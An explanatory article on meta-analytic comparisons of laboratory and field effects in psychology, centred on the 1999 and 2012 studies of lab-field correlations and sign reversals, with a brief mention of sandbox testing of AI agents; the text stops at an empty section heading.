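# Do laboratory effects hold in the field? Meta-analytic comparisons in psychology and their use for AI agents

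## What it means for a laboratory finding to hold in the field

Psychologists study human behaviour in the laboratory and in the field. In a laboratory, usually a room at a university, a researcher decides what happens to each participant and records the response. In the field, researchers study people where they already live and work, such as offices, hospitals, classrooms and streets. Some questions have attracted enough studies of both kinds that researchers can check whether the two sets of results agree. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, did this for 38 results and found a correlation of .73 between laboratory and field. To interpret that correlation, readers need to know which results it was based on and which of several meanings of "agree" it measures.

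### Laboratory and field

Aggression can look very different in the laboratory and in the field. Anderson and Bushman (1997), in *External Validity of "Trivial" Experiments*, begin with two invented scenes. In the first, Frank, a car worker, smashes his elbow on a hot July day, and his supervisor yells at him. He stops at a bar, drinks several beers while his baseball team loses, and comes home late to an angry wife. They fight, and she ends up with a broken jaw. In the second, Emilio takes part in a psychology experiment, where he has an alcoholic drink and plays 25 rounds of a reaction-time game against someone in the next room. Before each round he chooses the strength of the electric shock his opponent will get for losing. He decides that his opponent deserves the maximum and chooses it for the last five rounds.

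Emilio's afternoon is fairly typical of laboratory studies of aggression. A session may last only 50 minutes, the victim is a stranger whom the participant never sees (and who often does not exist), and the harm consists of shocks or blasts of noise. Assault outside the laboratory typically involves people who know each other, grows out of mutual provocation and leaves someone injured. Other laboratory measures look even stranger. In the "aggression machine" procedure, which dates from 1961, the participant plays teacher and punishes a learner's mistakes by pressing one of ten buttons, for punishment that ranges from barely perceptible to excruciating. In another procedure, a rude experimenter insults the participant, who then fills in a rating form that supposedly affects whether the experimenter keeps his job.

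Aggression in the laboratory and aggression on the street fit the same concept, in which one person tries to harm another and expects to succeed. Anderson and Bushman insist that relations between concepts, rather than their particular instances, should carry over from one setting to the other. A name that enrages a five-year-old will have little effect on a 35-year-old, yet "insults increase aggression" may be true of both. A *lab-field pair*, the unit of all the comparisons that follow, therefore consists of two numbers for one conceptual relation, such as that between anonymity and aggression, with one number from each setting. Someone has to judge, without a formula, whether the two sets of studies really concern the same relation.

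"Laboratory" and "field" describe a study's setting, not its design, although people often talk as if they described the design too. In an experiment, the researcher changes something and randomly assigns who gets which version. In a correlational study, such as a survey or a search through records, the researcher measures things as they are. Either design can be used in either setting. Emilio took part in a laboratory experiment, because participants were randomly assigned, half to drink alcohol and half to drink a placebo. Giving students a hostility questionnaire and then letting them set shock levels is a correlational study in a laboratory, since nobody can assign people to be hostile. Comparing the questionnaire scores of violent and non-violent prisoners is a correlational study in the field. In a field experiment, a researcher could toss a coin to decide whether a driver sits through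 a green light in an expensive car or a cheap one, and count how often the drivers behind honk.

Field experiments on aggression more serious than honking a car horn are rare, because researchers cannot ethically provoke a real assault. So when a laboratory effect and a field effect differ, the cause may be the study design or the people studied, as well as the setting.

### Effect sizes and their averages

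Shock-button presses and police reports have no common unit, so comparing them requires a unitless measure. Psychologists call such a measure an *effect size*, and two appear throughout this literature.

The *standardized mean difference*, d, is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose that participants who drank alcohol choose an average shock level of 6, those who drank a placebo choose 5, and the standard deviation is 2. Then d = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5, so the group averages differ by half a standard deviation. The *correlation coefficient*, r, describes how closely two quantities vary together, from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). It suits questions without two natural groups, such as whether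 people with higher hostility scores give stronger shocks.

When the two groups are equally large, one can turn d into r:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

For d = 0.5 this gives 0.5 / √4.25, or about .24. The 4 is an approximation that assumes equal groups. R Documentation's *d_to_r*, the manual entry for a conversion function in the statistical language R, gives the general formula, which replaces the 4 with a larger number as the groups become more unequal in size. With 90 people in one group and 10 in the other, a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of only about .15. Converting every result into one measure can therefore create small discrepancies that have nothing to do with behaviour.

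Many papers label effect sizes using the benchmarks of the statistician Jacob Cohen, who proposed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large values of d, and .10, .30 and .50 as the counterparts for r. The two sets do not match exactly, since a "large" d of 0.8 converts to an r of .37, which is closer to "medium".

Single studies are noisy, so comparisons of laboratory and field usually rely on *meta-analysis*, a statistical average of the results of many studies of one question. The analyst computes an effect size for each study and averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are mostly the larger ones. If a study of 300 people finds d = 0.2 and a study of 100 finds d = 0.6, the weighted average is near 0.3, whereas a plain average would be 0.4. In Anderson and Bushman's tables, 86 laboratory estimates of the effect of alcohol on aggression average d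 = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.29 to 0.45.

An average can hide a lot. The same tables contain 28 laboratory estimates of the effect of hot temperatures on aggression, and these average d = 0.06, practically nothing. But the 12 estimates from neutral situations average 0.25, while the 14 from situations with something else unpleasant in them average −0.09. A feature of studies that goes with larger, smaller or reversed effects in this way is a *moderator*. (Here the evidence for one is thin, since both confidence intervals include zero.)

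A meta-analysis compares laboratory and field results by treating the setting as a moderator. Violent media have an average effect on aggression of d = 0.87 in laboratory studies and 0.42 in field studies. Trait aggressiveness, a person's general tendency to aggress as measured by questionnaires, instead correlates more strongly with aggressive behaviour outside the laboratory (r = .42) than inside it (r = .25). Anderson and Bushman had predicted this second difference because most of the field studies looked at people with histories of violence, while most of the laboratory studies looked at college students. That difference in participants has little to do with the setting itself.

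EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for social scientists who run experiments, warns that unless researchers assign a moderator at random, an unobserved feature that accompanies it may cause the difference in effects. Nobody randomly assigns research questions or participants to the lab or the field, so a gap between the two settings is good evidence that results differ but much weaker evidence about why.

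### Internal and external validity

The standard terms for each setting's strengths come from a 1957 article by the psychologist Donald Campbell. *Internal validity* is the degree to which a study shows that the presumed cause produced the effect. Campbell, as quoted by EGAP, asked, "did in fact the experimental stimulus make some significant difference in this specific instance?" *External validity* is the degree to which the finding holds for other people, places and times. Campbell and Stanley (1963) add other treatments and outcome measures to that list in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, which draws heavily on the 1957 article.

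Campbell and Stanley name eight kinds of rival explanation that can undermine internal validity. One is "history", meaning other events that happen between a first measurement and a second. If a town makes its bars close earlier and assaults fall the next month, the cause may be the new closing time, or it may be a cold spell that kept people at home. Frank's evening presents the same problem, because heat, pain, a humiliating boss, beer and a lost game all precede the broken jaw, and no one can work out afterwards how much each contributed. In Emilio's experiment, chance alone determines who gets alcohol and who gets a placebo, so if the drinkers choose stronger shocks on average, alcohol is the likely reason.

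The price is that the laboratory has stripped away most of what surrounds drinking anywhere else. Campbell and Stanley observe that the two validities are often at odds in just this way, because a feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. From there it is a short step to the common view that laboratory studies have high internal and low external validity and that field studies have the reverse. Anderson and Bushman resist that step. If a field study cannot establish what caused what, they argue, it has no causal finding to generalize either, however lifelike it is. And whether laboratory findings reappear elsewhere is something one can go and check. (The psychologist Douglas Mook had argued in 1983 that many artificial experiments do not need to resemble everyday life at all, which is a separate defence.)

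Later versions of Campbell's scheme add *statistical conclusion validity* and *construct validity* to the original two types of validity (West and Thoemmes, 2010, *Campbell's and Rubin's Perspectives on Causal Inference*). Construct validity concerns which ingredient of a treatment causes the effect and which aspect of the outcome changes. A real laboratory effect could fail to reappear in the field if, say, pressing a noise button reflects competitiveness more than a wish to hurt. Anderson and Bushman cite a 1989 review which found that effect sizes from written and physical measures of laboratory aggression correlated at r = .71, so the odd-looking procedures do seem to capture something in common. Field data are still needed to establish whether these measures also agree with assault.

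### Three measures of agreement

Researchers usually summarize a set of lab-field pairs with the *lab-field correlation*, which is the correlation coefficient r again, this time calculated across the pairs. Each pair consists of one phenomenon's effect size in the laboratory and its effect size in the field. A high correlation means that phenomena with relatively large effects in the laboratory also tend to have relatively large effects in the field.

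The word "relatively" is important. The table below shows four invented phenomena and two invented sets of field results for them, with all effects expressed as d.

| | Laboratory | Field, if every effect halves | Field, if every effect drops by 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Phenomenon 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Phenomenon 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Phenomenon 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
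| Lab-field correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average difference from laboratory | | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Sign reversals | | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Both sets of field results correlate perfectly with the laboratory results. If every effect halves, someone who relied on the laboratory results would be right about every direction but would expect twice the actual benefit. If every effect drops by 0.30, the same person would be wrong about the direction of two phenomena, would find no effect for a third, and would get a quarter of the expected effect for the fourth. The lab-field correlation is the same in both cases because its calculation expresses each effect as a distance from the average of its own list, scaled by the spread of that list. Adding a constant to all the field effects, or multiplying them all by a positive number, therefore does not change the correlation.

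The correlation between laboratory and field effects can also be low when the effects themselves nearly match. If four laboratory effects are 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33, and the corresponding field effects are 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30, the correlation is −1. Yet no pair differs by more than 0.03 and no sign changes, so for any practical purpose the laboratory findings hold in the field. When all the effects in a collection are about the same size, the correlation reflects trivial differences in their order.

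The lab-field correlation also depends on the direction in which each difference is computed, which is often arbitrary. Researchers can compute a sex difference as men minus women or as women minus men, and switching flips the sign of both the lab and the field effect. Flipping the second and fourth of the pairs just given raises the correlation from −1 to above .99, although the people and their behaviour have not changed. The effects are now spread out on both sides of zero, so the correlation mostly reflects the matching signs within each pair.

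So a comparison should also report the *difference in size*, as an average gap or a ratio, and the share of *sign reversals*, meaning pairs in which the effect is positive in one setting and negative in the other. Mitchell (2012) pointed out that the pairs behind the 1999 result vary considerably despite the strong overall correlation, and in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* he reported changes of sign separately. However, a count of reversals treats a shift from 0.02 to −0.02 the same as one from 0.40 to −0.40, even though the smaller shift may be pure noise. In Anderson and Bushman's data, men exceed women in verbal aggression by d = 0.13 in the laboratory and by 0.03 in the field. The signs match, but the field figure comes from three estimates and has a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.22, so the true field difference could easily be in the opposite direction.

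Which measure matters most depends on the purpose. According to West and Thoemmes, researchers in the tradition that Campbell founded have historically cared more about the direction of an effect, while those who follow the rival approach of the statistician Donald Rubin try to estimate its exact magnitude. A theorist who wants to know whether anonymity makes people more aggressive can accept a halved effect, but a city deciding whether to pay for better street lighting based on that theory has to take the halving into account. Both would need to know if the effect reversed in the field.

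Laboratory effects can shrink or reverse in the field even when laboratory and field results are highly correlated. Acting on a laboratory result may waste money if the effect shrinks or do harm if it reverses. People who test AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating software tools) face the same problem. They observe an agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated or simulated environment, and must judge from that what it will do in *open deployment*, with real people, systems and consequences.

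## The 1999 comparison of 38 laboratory and field results

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman wrote *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* in reply to a common complaint from psychologists who work on practical problems, that laboratory experiments are so artificial that they turn up only trivial facts. Some experiments do use conditions that nobody learns under outside a laboratory. In a 1968 memory study by Dallett and Wilcox, some participants memorized word lists while standing with their heads inside an oddly shaped box containing flashing coloured lights. They later recalled the lists with or without the box, and they did best when the conditions for studying and recalling were the same. Psychologists had similar arguments about research on leadership, management and personnel selection, and Anderson and Bushman had already replied to critics of aggression research.

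Among defenders of the laboratory, Mook thought an artificial setting was better for finding out whether something can happen at all, or whether an effect is strong enough to appear under conditions that should prevent it. Others pointed out that every generalization is risky. A result from one factory may fail in the next, so it seems unfair to single out the laboratory.

Neither reply settles whether laboratory findings reappear elsewhere, and psychologists had been testing that on a growing scale. Some tested a single finding in a new setting. Godden and Baddeley (1975) had scuba divers learn word lists underwater or on land, and the divers remembered more when they recalled a list where they had learned it, much as the people with the box had. Others used meta-analysis to compare all the laboratory and field studies of one phenomenon, such as the link between anonymity and aggression,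 and Anderson and Bushman did this for aggression as a whole. The 1999 paper extended the comparison to many areas of psychology.

### From 288 articles to 38 pairs

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman searched a database of psychology publications for meta-analyses in four journals: *Psychological Bulletin*, the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, and *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. They deliberately favoured social psychology because many of the loudest critics had social psychologists' laboratories in mind. The search found 288 articles. They discarded those that dealt only with methods, gave no separate results for laboratory and field, or overlapped with a newer meta-analysis. The remaining 21 meta-analyses supplied 38 pairs of laboratory and field results.

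The 1999 comparison expressed every effect as d, converting correlations where necessary, and weighted the averages by sample size where the original reports allowed it. Nine of the 38 pairs appear below, with the number of samples in each average shown in brackets.

| Relation | Laboratory d | Field d |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity and aggression | 0.57 (18) | 0.44 (4) |
| Difficulty of a goal and performance | 0.62 (47) | 0.44 (23) |
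| Social loafing (working less hard in a group than alone) | 0.47 (140) | 0.25 (23) |
| Type A personality (competitive and impatient) and aggression | 0.34 (9) | 0.97 (3) |
| Age and mastery of job training | −0.61 (17) | −0.52 (31) |
| Age and time taken to finish job training | 0.70 (3) | 1.35 (2) |
| Gender and helping | −0.18 (16) | 0.27 (83) |
| Ingratiation (flattery and the like) and the evaluations it earns | 0.38 (54) | −0.07 (15) |
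| Expectations about a test and scores on recognition tests | −0.07 (41) | 0.28 (14) |

The pairs are spread unevenly across topics. Ten come from a single meta-analysis of depression and the way people explain good and bad events, and six concern differences between men and women. For some pairs, "field" is a loose label. As Mitchell notes, the 1999 comparisons include some between real and artificial groups, and one pair compares written, audio and video trials with live trials.

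Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman checked whether this imbalance was responsible for the lab-field correlation of .73. The correlation was .75 without the six gender pairs, and still .73 when they kept only the two overall results from the depression meta-analysis. They had to leave out two other meta-analyses, one on whether attitudes predict behaviour and one on whether feedback improves performance, because neither gave separate effect sizes for laboratory and field studies. Both had found no significant difference between the two settings, so omitting them did not make laboratory and field results look more alike.

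They concluded that the psychological laboratory "has been discovering truth, not triviality", and argued that the correlation would otherwise have been close to zero. They also noted that .73 is well above Cohen's benchmark of .5 for a large correlation and converts to a d of 2.14, which they called huge.

Comparing .73 with Cohen's benchmarks and with zero makes it sound more impressive than it is. Cohen's benchmarks are rules of thumb for the strength of relations in behavioural research, not for how closely two sets of results should agree before anyone relies on one to predict the other. A correlation above zero means only that the relative size of a laboratory effect is some guide to the relative size of the field effect. That is enough to answer critics who think laboratory work is pointless, but it doesn't help much in judging how often, or how badly, a laboratory result will mislead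 someone who acts on it.

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman also concluded that field studies have better internal validity than many laboratory researchers believe. If field researchers regularly mistook coincidences for causes, their results should not agree so well with those of controlled experiments. This argument is strongest when the laboratory effect comes from a randomized experiment, as it does for anonymity. However, 22 of the 38 pairs concern sex, age, personality or depression, so the laboratory studies are as correlational as the field studies. For example, if heavy drinking goes with both Type A personality and aggression, it could produce the same misleading result in both settings.

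### Reasons to think .73 too low or too high

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman gave two reasons why the correlation might understate the agreement between laboratory and field results. One is that field studies sometimes find a causal relation that doesn't exist or miss one that does, and either error moves the field result away from a correct laboratory result.

The college students who take part in laboratory studies differ from each other less than people in general do in intelligence or antisocial personality, which reduces the measured effects of these traits. A uniform group in a controlled room also produces less random variation, so the effect of a manipulation stands out more. We should therefore expect personality to have larger effects in the field and manipulations to have larger effects in the laboratory. As noted above, this is true of trait aggressiveness and violent media, respectively.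 Type A personality also has a much stronger relation with aggression in the field, while anonymity and difficult goals have weaker effects there.

Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman treat this as something that artificially lowers the correlation. That is reasonable for a theorist, since the underlying relation may be the same in both settings. But for someone who wants to use a laboratory result, the effect size is wrong if student samples make Type A personality look about a third as important as it is among other people, whatever the reason.

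They also gave two reasons why agreement was so high. Averaging many studies cancels out the peculiarities of each one, just as a larger sample gives a steadier result. And psychologists write meta-analyses only about topics that have attracted a lot of research, which tend to be the ones where the theories and methods worked. For both reasons, the .73 is less informative about a new laboratory finding. The peculiarities of a single new study have not been averaged out, and nobody knows yet whether it will start a successful line of research. Its finding is probably less likely to hold in the field than the 38 results in the table.

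The averages are not very stable either. Fourteen of the 38 field averages rest on three samples or fewer, and the random error in such small collections would normally lower a correlation. Some of the printed confidence intervals also contain errors. For trait aggressiveness, the intervals (0.18 to 0.29 in the laboratory, 0.38 to 0.47 in the field) do not include their own effects, 0.49 and 0.93. These d values convert to correlations of about .24 and .42, in the middle of the intervals, so it looks as if someone converted the effects to d but not the intervals. This does not affect the .73 correlation, which depends only on the effects.

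### The reversals in the table

The 1999 paper does not count sign reversals, but its table contains 6 among the 38 pairs, or 16%. Three of them are at the bottom of the table above: gender and helping, ingratiation, and expectations about recognition tests. The others are:

- gender and the effectiveness of leaders (0.07 in the laboratory, −0.03 in the field)
- participation in setting a goal and performance (−0.03 and 0.12)
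- depression and the tendency to explain good outcomes by the difficulty of the task (−0.20 and 0.61)

In a seventh pair, on gender and leadership style, the effect falls from 0.22 in the laboratory to a printed value of −0.00 in organizations. It is more sensible to say that the effect disappeared, though the minus sign might strictly count as a reversal.

Some of the six reversals are more convincing than others. For leader effectiveness and for participation in goal setting, the confidence intervals in both settings include zero, so there may be no effect in either. The task-difficulty pair has the largest gap in the table, but its field figure comes from only two samples. The gender and helping pair has 83 field samples, but the table gives no interval for the field effect. In the remaining two pairs, the laboratory and field intervals lie on opposite sides of zero. Ingratiation improved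 evaluations in the laboratory (0.33 to 0.43) and slightly worsened them in the field (−0.13 to −0.00, which barely excludes zero). The effect of test expectations was slightly negative in the laboratory (−0.13 to −0.01) and positive in the field (0.14 to 0.42).

Two of the reversals are fairly well supported by the printed figures, two could easily be noise, and two are hard to judge. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman took a mismatch between laboratory and field results as a reason for more research, not as evidence that someone had failed. They thought different psychological processes might be at work in the two settings, or the same processes at different strengths.

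### How the choice of signs changes the correlation

The lab-field correlation depends on which direction of each effect counts as positive, as the invented pairs in the previous section showed. The 1999 table contains a real example. Older trainees master less of their job training, which appears as a negative effect, and take longer to finish it, which appears as a positive one, although both results mean that older trainees do worse. If the researchers had recorded speed instead of time, the same behavior would have given −0.70 and −1.35 for the second pair instead of 0.70 and 1.35.

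Meta-analysts who test a prediction usually avoid this problem by coding results that support the prediction as positive and results that contradict it as negative, as Replicability-Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) explains. That keeps the signs consistent within one meta-analysis, but the 38 pairs come from 21 meta-analyses, and no common rule relates the sign of a gender difference in helping to the sign of an effect of difficult goals.

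The correlation changes with the sign convention. The following figures are recalculated from the published effect sizes, which are rounded to two decimals, and do not appear in the 1999 paper. With the signs as printed, the correlation is .72, which matches the published .73 apart from rounding. Recording speed instead of time for the older trainees raises it to .75. Thirteen of the 38 laboratory effects are negative as printed, and reversing both signs in those pairs, so that every laboratory effect is positive, lowers the correlation to .56.

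| Convention | Average laboratory d | Average field d | Lab-field correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs as printed | 0.20 | 0.26 | .72 |
| Every laboratory effect positive | 0.38 | 0.35 | .56 |
| Every field effect positive | 0.33 | 0.42 | .48 |

When the effects have mixed signs, some pairs are well above the average in both settings and others are well below it in both, and the gap between these two groups raises the correlation. Making all the laboratory effects positive removes most of this gap, so the correlation then mainly reflects whether larger laboratory effects go with larger field effects.

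In a small set of pairs, the choice of which group to subtract from which can change the correlation substantially. Mitchell calculated a correlation of −.03 for the six gender pairs. If we compute the helping difference as women minus men instead of men minus women, and leave the other five pairs alone, the correlation becomes .47. Yet the laboratory and field results for helping point in opposite directions, and they disagree just as much after the change.

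The setting with the higher average effect depends on the sign convention. With the signs as printed, the field average is higher. When every laboratory effect is made positive, the laboratory average is higher, partly because any pair that disagrees about direction then counts as a positive laboratory effect and a negative field effect. Making every field effect positive instead favors the field average. The table therefore gives no good reason to believe that effects are generally stronger in either setting.

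One can avoid the problem by measuring effects from zero instead of from their averages. This gives a correlation *through the origin*:

r₀ = Σ(lab × field) / √(Σlab² × Σfield²)

The coefficient is the sum of the products of the two effects in each pair, divided by the square root of the sum of squared laboratory effects times the sum of squared field effects. Reversing the signs of both effects in a pair leaves their product and squares unchanged, so the result for the 38 pairs is 7.09 / √(7.66 × 10.84), or about .78, under every sign convention.

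The correlation through the origin, .78, is higher than the published figure, but it is mostly evidence about direction and doesn't show that laboratory effects predict field effects any better. Pairs of effects raise it simply by having the same sign. If every field effect were exactly 0.35 in the direction of the laboratory effect, the size of a laboratory effect would not predict the size of the field effect, yet the correlation through the origin would be .84, higher than the real value.

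The evidence about direction is good, because laboratory and field effects have the same sign in 31 of the 38 pairs, far more than the 19 or so expected by chance. The evidence about size is weaker. The correlation of .56 is the best guide to it, because someone who has only a laboratory result already knows its direction and wants to know what its size implies for the field. With 38 pairs, the confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly .3 to .7, assuming the pairs are independent, which the ten from the depression meta-analysis are not.

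The laboratory and field effects in a pair often differ a lot in size. They are 0.27 apart on average, whatever the sign convention, while the average laboratory effect is only 0.38 in absolute size. Ten of the laboratory effects lie between 0.30 and 0.50, a range many psychologists would call small to medium. The matching field effects, measured in the same direction, range from −0.07 for ingratiation to 0.97 for Type A personality.

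## The larger comparisons of 2012 and 2015

Thirty-eight pairs are too few to show whether laboratory results hold up better in some areas of psychology than in others. Gregory Mitchell therefore collected 217 pairs for *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012). The overall lab-field correlation was .71, close to the earlier .73, but it varied greatly between areas. Laboratory and field results agreed closely in *industrial-organizational (I-O) psychology*, which studies selection, training, leadership and performance at work, and much less closely in social psychology. Vanhove and Harms (2015), in *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science*, then compared 203 pairs from research on work alone and found a correlation of only .61, which makes it harder to say how well even workplace findings hold up.

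### Mitchell's 217 pairs

Mitchell searched several databases for meta-analyses whose abstracts contained both a word like "laboratory" or "simulated" and a word like "field" or "naturalistic". From more than 1,100 papers he kept 82 meta-analyses that gave effect sizes for both settings, and he converted every effect to r. Like the 1999 team, he defined "field" loosely. Some of his pairs compare groups assembled by an experimenter with existing groups, or forgiveness of imagined wrongs with forgiveness of real ones. When a meta-analysis covered several kinds of setting, he used the one least like a laboratory as the field setting. For example, from a meta-analysis on alcohol that covered traditional laboratories, a "bar lab" and the field, he compared the traditional laboratories with the field.

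The two overall correlations are so similar partly because they share data, so Mitchell's .71 extends the earlier result more than it independently confirms it. For the four journals already searched in 1999, Mitchell looked only at later issues and relied on the 1999 search for the earlier ones. At least one of the reversals in the 1999 table, on expectations about a test, also appears among Mitchell's.

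Mitchell's correlation also leaves out one pair of effects, from a 1991 meta-analysis of how the distance between a group's members affects its permeability (roughly, how freely outsiders pass through it). Imaginary groups showed a large effect, and real groups showed an effect in the opposite direction. With this pair included, the correlation falls to .64. One extreme pair can dominate a correlation, so Mitchell had good reason to report the result without it. But people consult a study like this to learn how often laboratory results are misleading, and these were badly misleading, so the lower figure deserves as much attention as the higher one.

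On average, laboratory and field effects were equally strong, both at r = .17, and the average difference between them was only .01. That small difference does not mean that individual effects matched, because pairs with a stronger laboratory effect cancel out pairs with a stronger field effect. The differences had a standard deviation of .18. If they follow a bell curve, about a third of the pairs lie further apart than .17, the size of the average effect itself. In 30 of 215 pairs (14%) the sign reversed. (Mitchell left two pairs out of this count because one of their effects was exactly zero.)

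Different types of field study also disagree with each other. For 42 of the pairs, Mitchell had results from a second type of field study. These correlated at .68 with the laboratory results (confidence interval .48 to .82) but only at .57 with the first set of field results (.32 to .74). Both intervals are wide, and the two types of field study may differ more than usual because he had put the conditions least like the laboratory in the first set. Still, these results don't suggest that one type of field study predicts another better than laboratory studies do. Part of the apparent failure of laboratory studies may be the ordinary difficulty of predicting any set of studies from another.

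### I-O psychology against social psychology

To compare subfields, Mitchell grouped the pairs mainly by the subject codes of PsycINFO, a database of psychology publications, because independent coders had assigned those codes. He had also sorted the pairs himself before he knew the codes.

| Classification | Subfield | Lab-field correlation | Sign reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsycINFO | I-O | .89 | 2 of 71 |
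| PsycINFO | Social | .53 | 21 of 80 |
| Mitchell's own | I-O | .82 | 8 of 96 |
| Mitchell's own | Social | .60 | 18 of 80 |

I-O psychology has a much higher correlation than social psychology by either method. Under the PsycINFO codes, the confidence intervals for the two correlations do not overlap (.83 to .93 for I-O, .35 to .67 for social psychology), and including the permeability pair would lower the social correlation to .29. The correlation for all subfields other than I-O combined is .55. Personality psychology resembles I-O, with a correlation of .83 and one reversal among 22 pairs. Most other subfields have too few pairs to judge. Developmental psychology's correlation of −.82, for instance, comes from three pairs.

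Mitchell's own classification reduces the gap in reversal rates from 23 percentage points to 14, partly because PsycINFO files 19 of the pairs under statistics and methods, whatever their subject. Four of those 19 reversed, and two of the four concern leadership style and performance at work, which most people would call I-O psychology. The figures most flattering to I-O psychology have been repeated most widely. Fradera (2012), in *How do occupational psychology lab experiments hold up in the real world?*, told occupational psychologists that reversals were nearly ten times as likely in social psychology as in their own field, but under Mitchell's classification they are less than three times as likely.

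Agreement also varies a lot within each subfield. The table below shows some of the topics Mitchell examined. The categories overlap because he took some from PsycINFO and added others of his own.

| Topic | Pairs | Lab-field correlation | Standard deviation of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational behaviour | 18 | .97 | .09 |
| Personnel management, selection and training | 14 | .92 | .12 |
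| Personality traits | 20 | .83 | .13 |
| Personnel evaluation and job performance | 21 | .74 | .16 |
| Leadership | 18 | .69 | .21 |
| Aggression | 17 | .63 | .13 |
| Groups | 43 | .63 | .19 |
| Social perception and cognition | 9 | .53 | .17 |
| Gender differences | 22 | .28 | .13 |

Gender differences have by far the lowest correlation between laboratory and field effects, mainly because the gender effects differ little from one another. A typical gender effect changes no more between laboratory and field than a typical personality effect does, and less than a typical job performance effect (last column).

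One can estimate how much this matters from the table, although Mitchell did not. If the effects within a topic are about equally spread out in the laboratory and in the field, with standard deviation s, then

(standard deviation of differences)² = 2s²(1 − r)

where r is the lab-field correlation. For organizational behaviour this gives s of about .37, and for gender about .11, so the workplace effects vary more than three times as widely. Suppose now that the gender effects varied as widely as the workplace ones but still moved just as far between settings as they do now. Their correlation would then be about .94. I-O psychology's impressive correlations therefore owe a good deal to the wide range of effects that I-O psychologists study, from negligible to very strong. For a practitioner this is only partly comforting. A shift of .13 is a minor error in a strong effect, but it wipes out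 or reverses a weak one.

The leadership results also don't fit a simple ranking of subfields. The lab-field correlation was .93 among leadership meta-analyses whose first author was a social psychologist and .63 among those whose first author was an I-O psychologist. With seven pairs in one group and ten in the other, the difference may well be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if I-O psychologists simply ran better laboratories.

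### Small effects and sign reversals

Mitchell also sorted the laboratory effects by absolute size into small (r up to .20), medium (above .20 and up to .40) and large (above .40). In the field, 22.7% of the small effects reversed direction (25 pairs), compared with 6.1% of the medium effects (4 pairs) and 2.6% of the large ones (1 pair). The one large effect that reversed must be the permeability pair, which he kept in this count.

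As Fradera points out, a small laboratory effect starts closer to zero, so a smaller change is enough to reverse its sign. Small effects are therefore not necessarily less trustworthy findings. Mitchell's figures can be used to check whether closeness to zero alone could produce the rates he observed.

The straight line that best fits his pairs is

field effect = 0.639 × laboratory effect + 0.062

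The following calculation is not in his paper. Dividing the slope by the correlation (.639 / .71) shows that the standard deviation of the field effects is .90 times that of the laboratory effects. Since the differences have a standard deviation of .18, this implies standard deviations of about .25 for the laboratory effects and .22 for the field effects. The field effects scatter around the line with a standard deviation of .22 × √(1 − .71²), or about .16. If that scatter follows a bell curve and is the same for effects of every size, the chance of a reversal is as follows.

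| Laboratory r | Expected field r | Chance of a sign reversal |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | .09 | 28% |
| .10 | .13 | 22% |
| .20 | .19 | 12% |
| .30 | .25 | 6% |
| .50 | .38 | 1% |

A laboratory effect of .10 has about a one-in-five chance of reversing in the field, close to the 22.7% that Mitchell observed for small effects, and the estimate for .30 matches his rate for medium ones. His results could therefore arise from equal scatter around one line, even if the research behind small effects were no worse. The match is less exact than it looks because the constant in the line depends on how researchers coded the signs, and an effect of −.10 would have an even chance of reversing. The scatter also combines real differences between settings with sampling error and with pairs in which the laboratory and field studies measured somewhat different things.

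Mitchell suggested that size partly explains the gap between subfields, since social psychologists had studied more small effects. Of the social psychology pairs, 53 had small laboratory effects, 20 medium and 8 large, while the I-O pairs divided almost evenly into 29, 22 and 21. He did not work out how much of the gap this could explain, but his reversal rates allow a rough estimate. If size were all that mattered, one would expect

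- in social psychology, (53 × .227 + 20 × .061 + 8 × .026) / 81, or about 17% reversals
- in I-O psychology, (29 × .227 + 22 × .061 + 21 × .026) / 72, or about 12%

The actual rates were 26% and 3%, so the mix of effect sizes explains only about 5 of the 23 points between them. Even that may be an overestimate, because social psychology supplied nearly half of the small effects, and whatever else makes its results reverse has probably inflated the rate for small effects in general. It could also be an underestimate, because the three size bands are too crude to show whether social psychology's small effects tend to be smaller than I-O psychology's.

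Most findings in social psychology are small enough that they are at greater risk of not holding in the field. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* reports a median of .18 for a large sample of correlations from social psychology articles, which is inside Mitchell's small band. The median was .28 in a second sample of correlations that researchers had mentioned in their text, which are more likely to be the main results. Published effects are larger in experimental and biological psychology, where researchers more often have reliable instruments, according to *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*.

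Myers and Twenge's social psychology textbook may give readers too favorable a picture. In a passage quoted in Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019), it cites Mitchell for the claim that effects in the field have mirrored those in the laboratory, "especially when the laboratory effects have been large". That is true of psychology as a whole, where the lab-field correlation for large effects is .83. But Mitchell found only eight large laboratory effects in social psychology. One reversed sharply in the field, and the other seven had a lab-field correlation of −.13. Seven pairs are too few to show whether large effects in social psychology hold up in the field.

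I-O psychology's correlation of .89 between laboratory and field results also does not apply to every workplace finding. The correlation was .53 for small laboratory effects (confidence interval .20 to .75), .84 for medium effects and .90 for large ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because small effects all lie between −.20 and .20, while large ones can lie far apart on both sides of zero. Even so, the .89 may not apply to a new, weak laboratory result in I-O psychology.

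### A second look at workplace research

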